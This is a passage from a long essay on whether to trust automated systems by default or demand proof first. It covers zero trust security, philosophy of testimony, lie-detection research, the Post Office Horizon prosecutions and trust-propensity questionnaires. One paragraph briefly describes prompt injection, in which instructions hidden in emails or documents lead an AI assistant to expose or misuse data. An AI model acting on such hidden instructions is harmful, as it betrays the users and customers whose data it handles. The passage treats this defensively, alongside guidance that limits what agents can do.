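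| Element | Starting from trust | Starting from zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Positive | Threats or malicious actors, inside or outside |
| Propensity | Varies from person to person | No presumptive trust |
| Prior experience | Affects how readily a person trusts | Becomes part of the zero trust stance |
| Ability, benevolence and integrity | The trustor assesses all three | Authentication and authorisation, with all traffic treated as hostile |
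| Vulnerability | The trustor accepts it | The trustor does not accept it |
| Risk | The trustor takes it | The trustor avoids or reduces it |
| Control and monitoring | Absent | Constant |
| Outcome | Trust | Trust, after successful authentication and authorisation |

The change to propensity is probably the hardest to make in people, though it is the easiest to make in software because a policy engine has no temperament to suppress. A clerk who likes computers will still like them after her manager announces a zero trust policy, so she has to notice her inclination and override it for every file. In *Strategies to Tackle Disinformation* (2025), Wylde concedes that people who have to do this while making several other judgements may become overwhelmed.

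In the 2023 model, prior experience means the trustor's own history, such as a clerk's memory of a program that once failed. Wylde includes this in the zero trust stance without explaining what happens to it. The security design instead uses records of the requester's past behavior. A closer translation would disregard the clerk's memory and use the program's error log.

Identity checks first replace ability, benevolence and integrity, but the 2025 paper brings all three back. In it, Wylde points out that ability can serve a bad purpose. A skilfully forged email is more likely than a clumsy one to get a clerk to change a customer's bank account. Mayer and colleagues normally treat more ability as a reason for more trust, but under zero trust it may be a reason for more checking until the clerk knows who sent the email.

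Wylde's 2023 paper goes further than the NIST security standard by describing access decisions as involving no acceptance of vulnerability or risk. NIST says that uncertainty cannot be eliminated, and it bases access rules partly on an acceptable level of risk. For example, an insurer that lets a clerk read a file is vulnerable to her copying it by hand. Zero trust can reduce the insurer's potential loss, but only refusing every request would eliminate it.

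Wylde's table also describes feedback as an end point in the older model and as continuous under zero trust. This is unfair to Mayer and colleagues, in whose model the trustor also learns from results. The difference is that the trustor learns after relying, while a zero trust system also checks before and during access.

### The five-stage version

The 2025 paper applies zero trust to individual pieces of information, with disinformation as the main concern. It adapts a sequence that other researchers developed for trust and then for distrust. The stages are inputs, beliefs, a decision, actions and feedback. The inputs are the trustor's propensity, an assessment of the information, the relationship with its source, the concerns of the field, and the institutional setting.

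Suppose the clerk gets an email saying that a customer has changed banks. If she trusts it, she believes the message, accepts the risk and updates the account. If she distrusts it, she expects deceit and does nothing. Under zero trust, according to Wylde, she holds the same negative beliefs as under distrust and also believes that someone has breached the network. She decides not to be vulnerable, but then verifies the identity behind the message, grants or withholds trust based on the result, and keeps monitoring.

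This contrast is helpful because it separates zero trust from distrust by what the person does next. Distrust leads to little or no interaction, while zero trust leads to a check, which the message may pass. The sequence is less convincing as a description of how people think. Wylde says its stages run in parallel under zero trust, and acknowledges the framework is mechanistic and linear and so misses some of the dynamics.

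### A verified sender can still be wrong

The refund program can pass every check in the architecture and still get the sum wrong. Authentication shows that the £412.60 came from the office's own program, and authorisation shows that the program was entitled to read the file. Neither checks whether the program applied the right rule to the payment dates.

In one of Kindervag's own cases, Cynthia Whitehead, who worked for the staffing company Randstad, used her legitimate access to mark more than a dozen former employees as still working, and collected their wages. She took about $300,000 over three years. A better login would not have stopped her, because she was using her own identity, but narrower permissions or an inspection of the payments might have.

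A version of the problem also arises with AI assistants. According to an ISACA article, attackers can hide instructions in emails, web pages and documents, and an AI system that processes them may expose or misuse data. Even an assistant with valid credentials could act on an instruction that a thief had hidden in a customer's letter.

Even a verified identity is uncertain. Kindervag called identity "ultimately unknowable" in computer systems, since a network receives only claims of identity, which may be forged. Xu, Gondal and colleagues (2025), in *The Erosion of Cybersecurity Zero-Trust Principles Through Generative AI*, argue that AI has made forgery easier by producing synthetic faces and CVs that can pass checks designed for real people.

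A defender of zero trust could rightly say that verification was always meant to cover more than identity. Kindervag wanted inspection, and the clerk can verify a figure by working it out herself, but that would again take her ten minutes a file. Wylde (2023) admits in *New Norms for AI* that checking the output of AI models, given its scale, is "well beyond human capabilities".

A better reply is that knowing a program's identity makes its track record usable. Wylde notes that an AI model's algorithm or sources may change. If the clerk has compared a hundred of the program's figures with her own, she has evidence about the version she tested. If the supplier replaces that version without telling her, she will go on relying on the old version's record. A check on which version produced the figure would alert her to the change, though she would still have to find out whether the new version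 calculates correctly.

### Monitoring in place of trust

Under Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition, trust doesn't depend on being able to monitor or control the other party. If the insurer watches everything the clerk does and can cut her off at once, it can get good conduct from her without trusting her. Kindervag makes use of this when he advises companies to tell staff about the monitoring, because people who know they are being watched are less tempted to misbehave. The "trust" that Wylde places at the end of the process would be better described as permission under the 1995 definition.

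Wylde's table overstates the contrast by describing the older model as one without control or monitoring. The definition allows both. A manager can trust a clerk and still have the accounts audited every year, as long as the manager would be willing to rely on her without the audit.

The objection may not matter much to a company protecting a database, which wants only the right people to have access, whatever the result is called. Kindervag would probably be glad to drop the word "trust". He argued that nobody can trust a packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, and that security staff should stop treating packets as if they were people. Monitoring can also help trust to develop, since a manager who has seen a year of clean records has reason to worry less.

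Both replies have limits in the refunds office. The clerk can have permission to use the program and still not know whether to accept a figure that nobody has checked. Monitoring may make her more careful, but it can only reveal the program's mistakes, not discourage them.

### Who verifies the verifier

The insurer that does not trust its network still has to rely on the equipment that does the checking. In NIST's design, this includes the policy engine, which decides whether to grant requests, the system that manages identities, the authority that issues digital certificates, and feeds of information about attacks, some of them from outside companies. NIST lists subversion of the decision process first among the threats to the architecture. An attacker who controls the policy engine can approve his own requests. Xu and colleagues describe a slower method, in which an attacker feeds false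 activity data to an algorithm that learns what normal behaviour looks like, until it accepts behaviour it should have flagged.

Figures can also agree because they share an error. Suppose the manager buys a second program to check the first. If both come from the same supplier and contain the same mistake about cancelled policies, they will agree on every wrong refund. Even the clerk's own calculation depends on the payment dates in the file, so if those dates are wrong, she and the program can agree on the wrong refund.

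So zero trust still relies on trust, but its best defence is that it moves that trust to a few places where people can examine it. An insurer can put its best engineers on one policy engine, log every decision and have outsiders test it, which it could never do for every laptop and employee. Cryptography can further reduce the trust required. Wylde discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it knows a secret without revealing it, so it doesn't have to trust the verifier to keep the secret safe. The defence is strong as long as somebody does examine the systems that do the checking. An office that buys a checking tool and never tests it is still presuming that a program can be trusted.

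### Whether checking requires suspicion

In the 2025 paper, Wylde gives zero trust the same beliefs as distrust, namely that the other party is incompetent, malevolent or deceitful, along with confident negative expectations. A verification rule does not require these beliefs or expectations. A clerk can obey the £400 rule while thinking well of the program, just as airport staff can screen an elderly passenger's hand luggage without believing that she has a bomb in it.

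It also fits badly with the later stages. If the clerk were confident that an email was a deception, proof of the sender's identity shouldn't be enough to make her trust it, since genuine senders can deceive too. If a successful check does change her mind, she was probably already uncertain. Wylde traces the term "zero trust" to Marsh, who could use zero to mean simply that an agent knew nothing about the other party. That starting point would suit the later stages better.

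NIST's wording suggests a way round the difficulty. NIST tells organisations that their equipment should "act as if an attacker is present" on the network, which is an instruction about conduct. It also tells them to assume that an attacker is there, but this assumption is about the network as a whole. An organisation can believe that an attacker is somewhere on its network without believing that any particular user is the attacker.

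The best argument for the negative beliefs is that security and disinformation involve real opponents. Someone who expects to be deceived may look for a forged address or an altered account number, while a neutral colleague checks only what the procedure lists. Wylde writes about disinformation, which by definition is meant to mislead, so expecting deception is more reasonable there than in the refunds office. That expectation fits poorly with a program whose mistakes are unintentional.

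### What anyone has tested

Wylde describes these papers as conceptual. They compare theories and standards, and the 2025 paper draws on a selective review of the literature. None includes an experiment comparing people who followed a zero trust rule with people who didn't, so they provide no evidence that the rule would help a clerk catch more wrong figures, or that she would still follow it at the end of the working week.

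The technical research has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of zero trust from January 2022 to August 2024 and report that 98% had only partial real-world validation or none. The exact figure is uncertain, because the body of the survey gives 98.54% as the share of studies that didn't fully cover when to verify, how to verify and how to confirm that the verification works. Only two studies fully covered all three. But the complaint about validation doesn't depend on that figure, because the survey repeats it for many individual studies, in hospitals, vehicles, factories and cloud services.

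In their survey, Xu and colleagues also found gaps in subjects that matter for human reliance. They found no study devoted to the infrastructure for continuous monitoring, although monitoring is central to zero trust. They also found no study that examined in depth how user behaviour, security culture and insider threats had evolved as organisations adopted zero trust, though one looked at how security culture affected adoption in the United Arab Emirates.

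Organisations have built zero trust systems despite the lack of published tests. Xu and colleagues excluded company papers and technical reports without peer review, but they mention that Google put zero trust principles into operation in 2014. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example systems that the agency worked on with 24 collaborators. These examples show that engineers can make the parts work together, but not that organisations suffer fewer or smaller breaches afterwards.

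Results are also hard to compare because zero trust isn't a single product. NIST calls it a set of guiding principles, and Kindervag (2025) describes it in the subtitle of *Zero Trust at 15* as a strategy that refused to become a product. Two companies can both claim to have adopted it after installing quite different systems.

### Guidance for AI systems

Government agencies have already begun to apply the doctrine to AI. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) gives joint advice from France's cyber security agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security on systems built around large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The advice includes limiting the systems' access rights to what they need, making their decision-making transparent, and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs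 Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported the advice's release in August 2025, but it named the French data protection authority as co-author, whereas ANSSI names itself.

An article from ISACA, which is not a regulator, goes into more detail about agents, meaning AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or updating records. An assistant might have access to customer records, personnel files and legal documents all at once, whereas an employee may need only a few systems. The article recommends that organisations keep an inventory of agents' identities, prefer credentials that expire quickly, and remove any standing access they can't justify. Following OWASP, a body that publishes lists of common software risks, it also recommends separating an agent's recommendation of an action from the execution of that action, and requiring approval for sensitive actions.

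The recommendation to separate the two steps suits the refunds office well. The program can calculate a refund of £412.60 and queue it, but it can't send the money until somebody approves it. This limits the damage from a stolen password or a hidden instruction. It stops a wrong figure only if the person approving it can tell that it is wrong, and with sixty files in the queue she may not check carefully.

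## Choosing the default: trust until disproved, or proof first

An office that installs a program to calculate refunds has to tell its clerks whether to rely on it before anyone has a record of its results. The clerks can accept the program's figures until one turns out to be wrong, or calculate refunds themselves until someone has shown that the program is accurate. Philosophers have long argued about the same choice when deciding whether to trust what another person says.

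### Whether a hearer needs a reason to believe

Suppose a colleague tells the clerk that a customer cancelled his policy on 3 March. She has no particular evidence about whether the colleague is careful and honest. Philosophers call his statement testimony, and they disagree about what entitles her to believe it.

Tyler Burge, in *Content Preservation* (1993), argues that the clerk may simply believe the message. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person who understands what someone presents to her as true is entitled to accept it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that the message makes sense, which is a sign that it came from a rational source. One function of reason is to find and present truths, so a rational source is, other things being equal, a guide to the truth. The clerk is entitled to believe the message even if she doesn't know this argument. Burge compares her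 to someone working through a long proof, who relies on her memory of the earlier lines without first proving that her memory is good.

C. A. J. Coady reaches a similar conclusion in *Testimony* (1992) by attacking the alternative. David Hume argued that people believe testimony because they have observed that it usually matches the facts. Coady replies that nobody has made nearly enough observations. Most of what the clerk knows about the reliability of other people came from other people, so she would be using testimony to justify testimony. He also imagines Martians whose reports match the facts no better than chance. Neither a visitor nor the Martians' own children could learn the Martian word for "tree", because speakers would use it as often when no tree was there as when one was. Coady concludes that a practice of reporting can exist only if a good share of the reports are true.

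In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker accepts that nobody can justify the whole practice of testimony from scratch, but replies that this doesn't give a hearer the right to trust whoever is speaking. The clerk can still assess this colleague on this subject, and Fricker requires her to stay alert to signs that he is insincere or doesn't know what he is talking about. The clerk can do this automatically, and she can draw on ordinary knowledge about people, such as that they are seldom wrong about their own names.

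In practice the two sides often agree. Burge's hearer gives up a belief when she finds a good reason against it, and Fricker's hearer usually believes her colleague at once. Burge and Fricker disagree about a hearer who has noticed nothing wrong because she wasn't looking. Burge thinks she is still entitled to her belief, but Fricker doesn't. A clerk who copies figures from a screen late in the afternoon is often in that position.

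### Applying the dispute to language models

On standard theories of testimony, a machine can't testify because it has no intentions, can't be held to the norms of assertion, and can't take part in a relation of trust. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), Ori Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that states a proposition, that a machine produces and delivers without another human directly involved, and that strikes the user as similar to human speech. The category lets philosophers ask when a user should believe a chatbot without first deciding whether the chatbot is an agent, but it doesn't settle whether the user should trust by default or ask for proof first.

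*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that a language model retains traces of people's testimony from its training text but doesn't count as a testifier, because no speaker in the exchange takes responsibility for the statement. The human reports behind an answer support it only if corrections to them survived data selection and training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice better than details of who said something, where it came from or what later discredited it. A chatbot might then reproduce the style of a medical guideline but not the notice that withdrew it.

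Ruyant (2026), discussed in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, takes the more radical view that a chatbot's output is a prop in a game of make-believe. He limits this to systems that learn without direct input from the world, and he grants that the text becomes news, scientific prose or a working program when people adopt it as such. This concession matters a lot for office use, because when the clerk signs a letter that a chatbot drafted, the insurer is making a statement to the customer, and somebody can be held responsible for it.

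Language models pose the most trouble for Burge's argument where it moves from an intelligible message to a rational source. A person usually has to understand a subject to write fluently about it, but a language model can write equally fluent sentences whether they are true or false. Burge later argued, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), that a mathematician could be entitled to rely on a computer's proof. But engineers build proof-checking software to get proofs right, whereas somebody has to find out how accurate a chatbot's output is. Coady's Martian example doesn't justify presuming that a chatbot is reliable either, because its words get their meaning from human speakers, and people would still understand it if it were wrong most of the time.

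Fricker's position also has a difficulty, because the user may have nothing to monitor. A colleague who is guessing might hesitate or avoid the question, but the refund program displays a wrong figure in the same typeface as a right one, so even an alert clerk can miss the error. To meet Fricker's standard, she has to check test results or a log of past errors. For machines, the philosophical argument for proof first therefore seems stronger, though it doesn't show how much a trusting user stands to lose.

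### How often a believer is right

In communication research, Timothy Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) holds that people mostly believe what others tell them because the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. They become suspicious only after a trigger, such as an apparent motive to lie, odd behaviour, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from a third party. If the suspicion is strong enough, they look for evidence, and may still end up believing the speaker.

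Levine thinks this default serves people well because most statements are honest. In a 2010 survey of 1,000 American adults by Serota, Levine and Boster, about 60% said they had told no lies in the past day, and about 5% told half of all the reported lies. The lies were self-reported, so the totals may be too low. People are also poor at catching lies when they try. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, judges correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

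In 2001 Park and Levine put the consequence into a formula:

*accuracy = (share of true statements × rate of accepting them) + (share of false statements × rate of rejecting them)*

For someone who believes everything, the second part is zero and accuracy equals the share of true statements. Suppose one refund program is right 95% of the time and another 60%. The table compares three clerks. The first accepts every figure, the second performs like Bond and DePaulo's judges, and the third is careful, accepting 90% of right figures and rejecting 80% of wrong ones. The careful clerk's rates are invented for the example.

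| | Program right 95% of the time | Program right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95% | 60% |
| Judges like Bond and DePaulo's participants | 60% | 55% |
| Careful clerk | 89.5% | 86% |

The clerk who accepts everything does better than the careful clerk when both use the good program, but far worse when both use the poor one. She does better with the good program because the careful clerk rejects several right figures for every wrong one caught. In a day's queue of sixty files, the clerk who accepts everything would pay 3 wrong refunds with the good program and 24 with the poor one. The careful clerk does better once the program is right less than about 89% of the time.

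Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes tested the formula in 2006 by varying the share of honest messages. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with that share, as the formula predicts. The formula should apply to machines too, since it is only arithmetic, but the judges' rates come from judging lies and may not carry over. The formula also treats a wrong refund and a needless rejection as equally bad, so an office using it to decide what to check would have to correct for that.

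A clerk who accepts everything can't find out which program she has. Levine's triggers help her less than they would with a person, because a program has no motive to lie and doesn't get nervous. She can still notice contradictions with something she already knows, warnings from others, and figures that look absurd, but £412.60 doesn't look absurd when the right amount is £389.15.

She could tell the two programs apart with a short trial. If she works out twenty randomly chosen refunds herself, which takes three hours and twenty minutes, she should expect to find about one wrong figure from the good program and eight from the poor one. If she rejects any program with four or more errors, she will misjudge either one less than 2% of the time, provided the errors are independent. Programs that were right 95% and 93% of the time would take much longer to tell apart. But the worst consequences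 of presuming trust come from programs that are far from reliable, and she can catch those in a morning by requiring proof first.

### Whether checking costs goodwill

Part of Kramer's case for presumptive trust was that checking changes how people behave. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), an experiment in which students played an employer and a worker. The worker had 120 points and could give up any number, and the employer received two points for each one given up. The employer first chose whether to impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. Each worker stated in advance how many points he would give up with the minimum and without it.

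A selfish worker gives nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so on a selfish view of people control always pays. The workers behaved differently:

| Minimum available to the employer | Average given when free | Average given when controlled | Employers who left the worker free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 74% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 52% |

Imposing the lowest minimum halved what the employer got. It forced selfish workers to give a little but led many others to give much less. With the highest minimum, the two effects almost cancelled out. Most workers who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. The reaction disappeared when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 themselves, so workers seem to have objected more to the employer's choice than to the limit.

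The size of the effect is in doubt. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) ran four repetitions of the groups with minimums of 5 and 10, using 476 participants. They also found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel out the benefit of control.

This argument against checking mostly doesn't apply to machines, because a refund program has no goodwill to withdraw. A language model's answers vary with the wording of a request, though, so telling it that an expert will check its answer could change the answer. An office could test whether that makes the answers better or worse, and would have no reason to worry about offending the model.

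If the manager rechecks refunds that the clerk has already approved, he is checking her as well as the program, and she may put less care into her own checks. Falk and Kosfeld's result with the imposed minimum suggests that a head-office rule covering every clerk would offend her less than one manager's decision to watch her. Their experiment had students exchanging points, which is very different from clerks approving refunds, but the rule would be easy enough to try.

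### The presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales have used both defaults for computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the earlier rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required proof first. Anyone who wanted to use a statement from a computer document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

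This approach required proof first, although the proof could be slight. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had given no trouble. She was familiar with the system but was not a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Parliament repealed it in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly. A party can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. According to the Ministry of Justice, whoever relies on the evidence then has to prove that the software was working. The Commission thought that a defendant with no knowledge of the machine might need to produce very little evidence to rebut the presumption.

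The barrister Paul Marshall, who acted for some of the people convicted under the new rule, blames the repeal on a "colossal" error. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, he thinks the Commission wrongly believed that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or caused by what the operator typed. If that were true, a presumption would do little harm, since the operator would know when something had gone wrong.

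### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If there was less in the till, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the shortfall and often prosecuted.

Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office argued for the change in the law when the Law Commission consulted on it. The Post Office secured over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015 without having to prove that Horizon was reliable. It knew of bugs that sub-postmasters couldn't see from their branches, and it didn't disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Defendants could deny taking the missing money, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence that might have rebutted the presumption.

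The same presumption applied in civil courts, including in Lee Castleton's case. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. He had no lawyer at the trial and could not show what was wrong with Horizon, so he lost, and the judge also ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. It could still have done harm by shaping what prosecutors prepared and what defence lawyers thought worth asking for, since lawyers seldom cite a rule that nobody is disputing. But the lack of citations makes it hard to say which convictions a different rule would have prevented.

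The High Court found Horizon unreliable in 2019, in a case brought by Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters. The Court of Appeal began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute. Compensation under the Horizon schemes had reached about £1.73 billion for over 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

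### For and against keeping it

The practical argument for the presumption is that so many cases would be affected without it. In 2024 the government said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change in the burden of proof could cause long delays. Section 69 would also cover far more now than Parliament intended in 1984, and the Ministry of Justice thinks it could extend to text messages and social media posts. Having to hear evidence about a phone's software before reading a text message would slow the courts greatly.

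Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces debates in which Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, answered the government. She asked how computer evidence can remain above the law if it is so pervasive, and complained that ministers had given the same reply to earlier bills. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must pass formal tests, and that India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He observed in the March debate that these countries' criminal courts have not ground to a halt.

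The government has also argued that the presumption was not the real cause of the Post Office convictions. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes them to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, since a prosecutor willing to hide a list of known bugs might also find a witness to say that the system worked.

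Capture, the accounting software that Post Office branches used before Horizon, supports the government's point. Lord Beamish told the Lords in the same debate that its program was wrong. A court convicted Patricia Owen on Capture evidence in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office decided in 2026 to contest her posthumous appeal. If Lord Beamish is right about the software, a rule requiring proof did not protect her. When courts accept a store detective's word about the tills as proof, they can come close to presumptive trust even though the law requires proof first.

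Even so, the presumption made it easier to conceal faults. Under section 69 the Post Office would have needed a witness to say that Horizon was working, and the defence could have asked that witness about faults. The presumption removed that requirement, so the Post Office could keep quiet about them. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, by a member of the Lords, similarly complains that the burden falls on the party without access to the system. This seems to me the strongest argument against the present rule, because it would hold even if computers were right nearly all the time.

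A customer who thinks her refund is too low is in much the same position as a sub-postmaster. If the insurer treats the program as right until she proves otherwise, she needs the calculation rules and the error log, which only the insurer has. The insurer could still let its clerks accept ordinary figures unchecked, as long as it accepts the burden of proof when a customer disputes one.

### Where the law stands

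In a call for evidence that closed on 15 April 2025, the government asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, and then withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed a new version that addressed much of the worry about delay. It would have abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. The court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable only in the remaining cases. According to Parallel Parliament, she withdrew this too after the minister offered to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their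 cases. Baroness Kidron called that route a "quick fix", and Lord Arbuthnot said it left the presumption in place.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, considered a draft in May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof that a computer was working in every case that uses its output. Baroness Chakrabarti's March amendment would not have required such proof in every case. The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates.

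The draft aims to make parties comply with existing conditions in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 129 applies when a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. It expressly does not affect the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. If the refund of £412.60 became evidence in a criminal trial, the insurer would have to prove that somebody had entered the right payment dates, but the court could still presume that the program had calculated the refund correctly.

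## Finding out what users already presume

The clerks in the refunds office will already differ in how far they trust automated systems, whatever default the office chooses. One may expect any program to work until it fails, while another checks her change from a ticket machine. Psychologists measure this difference with short questionnaires on propensity to trust, and a manager could give one to the whole office in a few minutes. He would learn something about how the clerks will regard the program at first, but much less about who will pay £412.60 without checking.

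### From trusting people to trusting machines

In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter published a scale for measuring trust between people. He thought that people's experiences with particular individuals grow into a general expectation about whether to believe what others say or write, and that this expectation is stable enough to count as part of someone's personality. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) extends the idea to machines. A clerk's general outlook, for example, gives her a starting level of trust in machines, which she then adjusts over years of using cash machines and satnavs.

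Merritt and colleagues wrote six statements about machines, and respondents say how far they agree with each. One reads "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". This nearly defines presumptive trust, but it covers machines in general, and respondents must decide for themselves what counts as a reason. Two clerks could both agree strongly, even if one would stop trusting the refund program after its first wrong figure and the other only after a customer had sued.

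The word "machines" covers both kettles and chatbots, so Jessup and colleagues tested a narrower term. They replaced "technology" with "automated agent" in a scale about technology. Fifty-five people filled in this version and two others, then placed bets in a game with a small robot as their partner. Only the reworded scale predicted both how trustworthy they thought the robot was and how far they trusted it with their bets. It makes sense that a more specific question would predict behaviour better, but a study of 55 people playing one game can't establish that.

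*Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* started with 609 items from 52 existing scales, reduced them to 47, and tested those on 669 people in Britain. The items cover the competence, benevolence and integrity of automated technology, along with a "trusting stance", a tendency to choose trust when the situation is uncertain and to feel good about it. The final scale has 14 items, and a short form has six.

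The trusting stance is the part of the scale closest to presumptive trust, because a person could have it without thinking well of machines. A clerk might consider most office software mediocre and still trust each new program until it fails, because she finds suspicion tiring. In practice the scale can't identify her, because people's answers on the four parts were closely correlated (typically 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers advise against interpreting the parts separately.

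Respondents thought they couldn't properly answer roughly a third of the items on benevolence and integrity when the items referred to machines. Yet their answers to those items followed much the same pattern as their other answers. People apparently have views on whether machines mean well, even if they find the question silly when asked to think about it.

In the same study, trust in people and trust in machines correlated at 0.45. A manager who knows that a clerk tends to trust colleagues therefore has some idea of how much she will trust software, but could easily be wrong.

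Some newer questionnaires on AI measure beliefs about one kind of system rather than a propensity to trust. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present one such scale, PT-LLM-8, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. It asks people how trustworthy they find large language models, and their answers may change as the models do.

### What goes into a score

A propensity score is usually the average of a person's answers, after reversing any negatively worded items. Suppose a questionnaire has six statements, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The clerk gives 4, 4, 5 and 3 to four favourable statements, and 2 and 1 to two unfavourable ones, such as a statement that machines usually let her down. The manager reverses the last two answers by subtracting each from 6, which gives 4 and 5. Her score is then 25 ÷ 6, or about 4.2.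 If he forgot to reverse them, he would get 3.2 and wrongly conclude that she was close to neutral about machines.

The average is useful only if the items measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is higher when people answer the items consistently. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. They also warn that a value above 0.95 suggests that the items repeat one another, and that adding items by itself raises alpha. The full set of 47 items on automated technology reached 0.96, which is a good reason to use the shorter versions.

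A score of 4.2 means the clerk says she is inclined to trust machines. She is more inclined to do so than a colleague who scored 2.8. The score doesn't measure her trust in the refund program, which she may never have seen. It also can't show that she trusts too much, because that depends on how often the program is right.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, propose score ranges for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a nine-item questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. They count a score of 2.30 or less as undertrust, 3.61 or more as overtrust, and anything between as adequate. They call the scale a measure of propensity to trust, but its items name a particular system, so it falls somewhere between propensity and trust in that system.

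The ranges come from surveys of 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 people about paying by face. Respondents watched a short video, completed the scale and then chose a phrase to describe their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". Beltrão and colleagues decided beforehand that both extremes were problematic, and based the limits on the scores of people near each one. The most trusting group averaged about 3.7 in both surveys.

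This procedure doesn't take into account how well the systems work. A customer who scored 3.8 would count as overtrusting a payment system that almost never failed, and one who scored 3.0 would count as having adequate trust in a dreadful one. Beltrão and colleagues say that the ranges are not normative and that anyone using them should interpret scores in context. With that warning, the ranges may be a useful prompt to look into a group's answers, but "overtrust" is too strong a word for a score that doesn't reflect the system's accuracy.

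### The belief that machines do not err

Some users have a more definite expectation, which psychologists call the perfect automation schema. A schema is a mental picture of how things of a certain kind behave. People with this schema expect a great deal of an automated system at first and are slow to forgive it after a failure, according to *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023).

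Someone with a high propensity to trust can still expect some mistakes. A clerk who is very willing to trust might assume that the program will get three of the day's sixty figures wrong and still be happy to use it. A colleague who holds the schema assumes it will get none wrong. She pays every refund without checking until she comes across a bad figure, then goes back to calculating them all by hand. She has gone from over-reliance to under-reliance even though the program's accuracy hasn't changed.

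*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire with two parts, one on high expectations and one on all-or-none thinking, roughly the view that a machine either works perfectly or is no good. In two studies, participants completed it and then used automated aids that made errors. Both parts were distinct from propensity to trust, and they were only weakly related to each other. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but people with high expectations did not. Huber and colleagues therefore suggest that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema.

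In three later studies, one of them with F-16 pilots whose aircraft could automatically avoid hitting the ground, people with high expectations trusted the automation more, but all-or-none thinking was not linked to trust. This and the earlier result could both be true, because the later studies looked at how much people trusted the automation, while the earlier result was about how far trust fell after an error. A manager would then want to know about the clerks' expectations before the program arrives, and about their all-or-none thinking before it makes its first visible mistake.

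He shouldn't assume that his staff hold the schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that newer research has contradicted the earlier evidence for it. Many clerks will have used enough bad software to expect errors.

### How well propensity predicts trust

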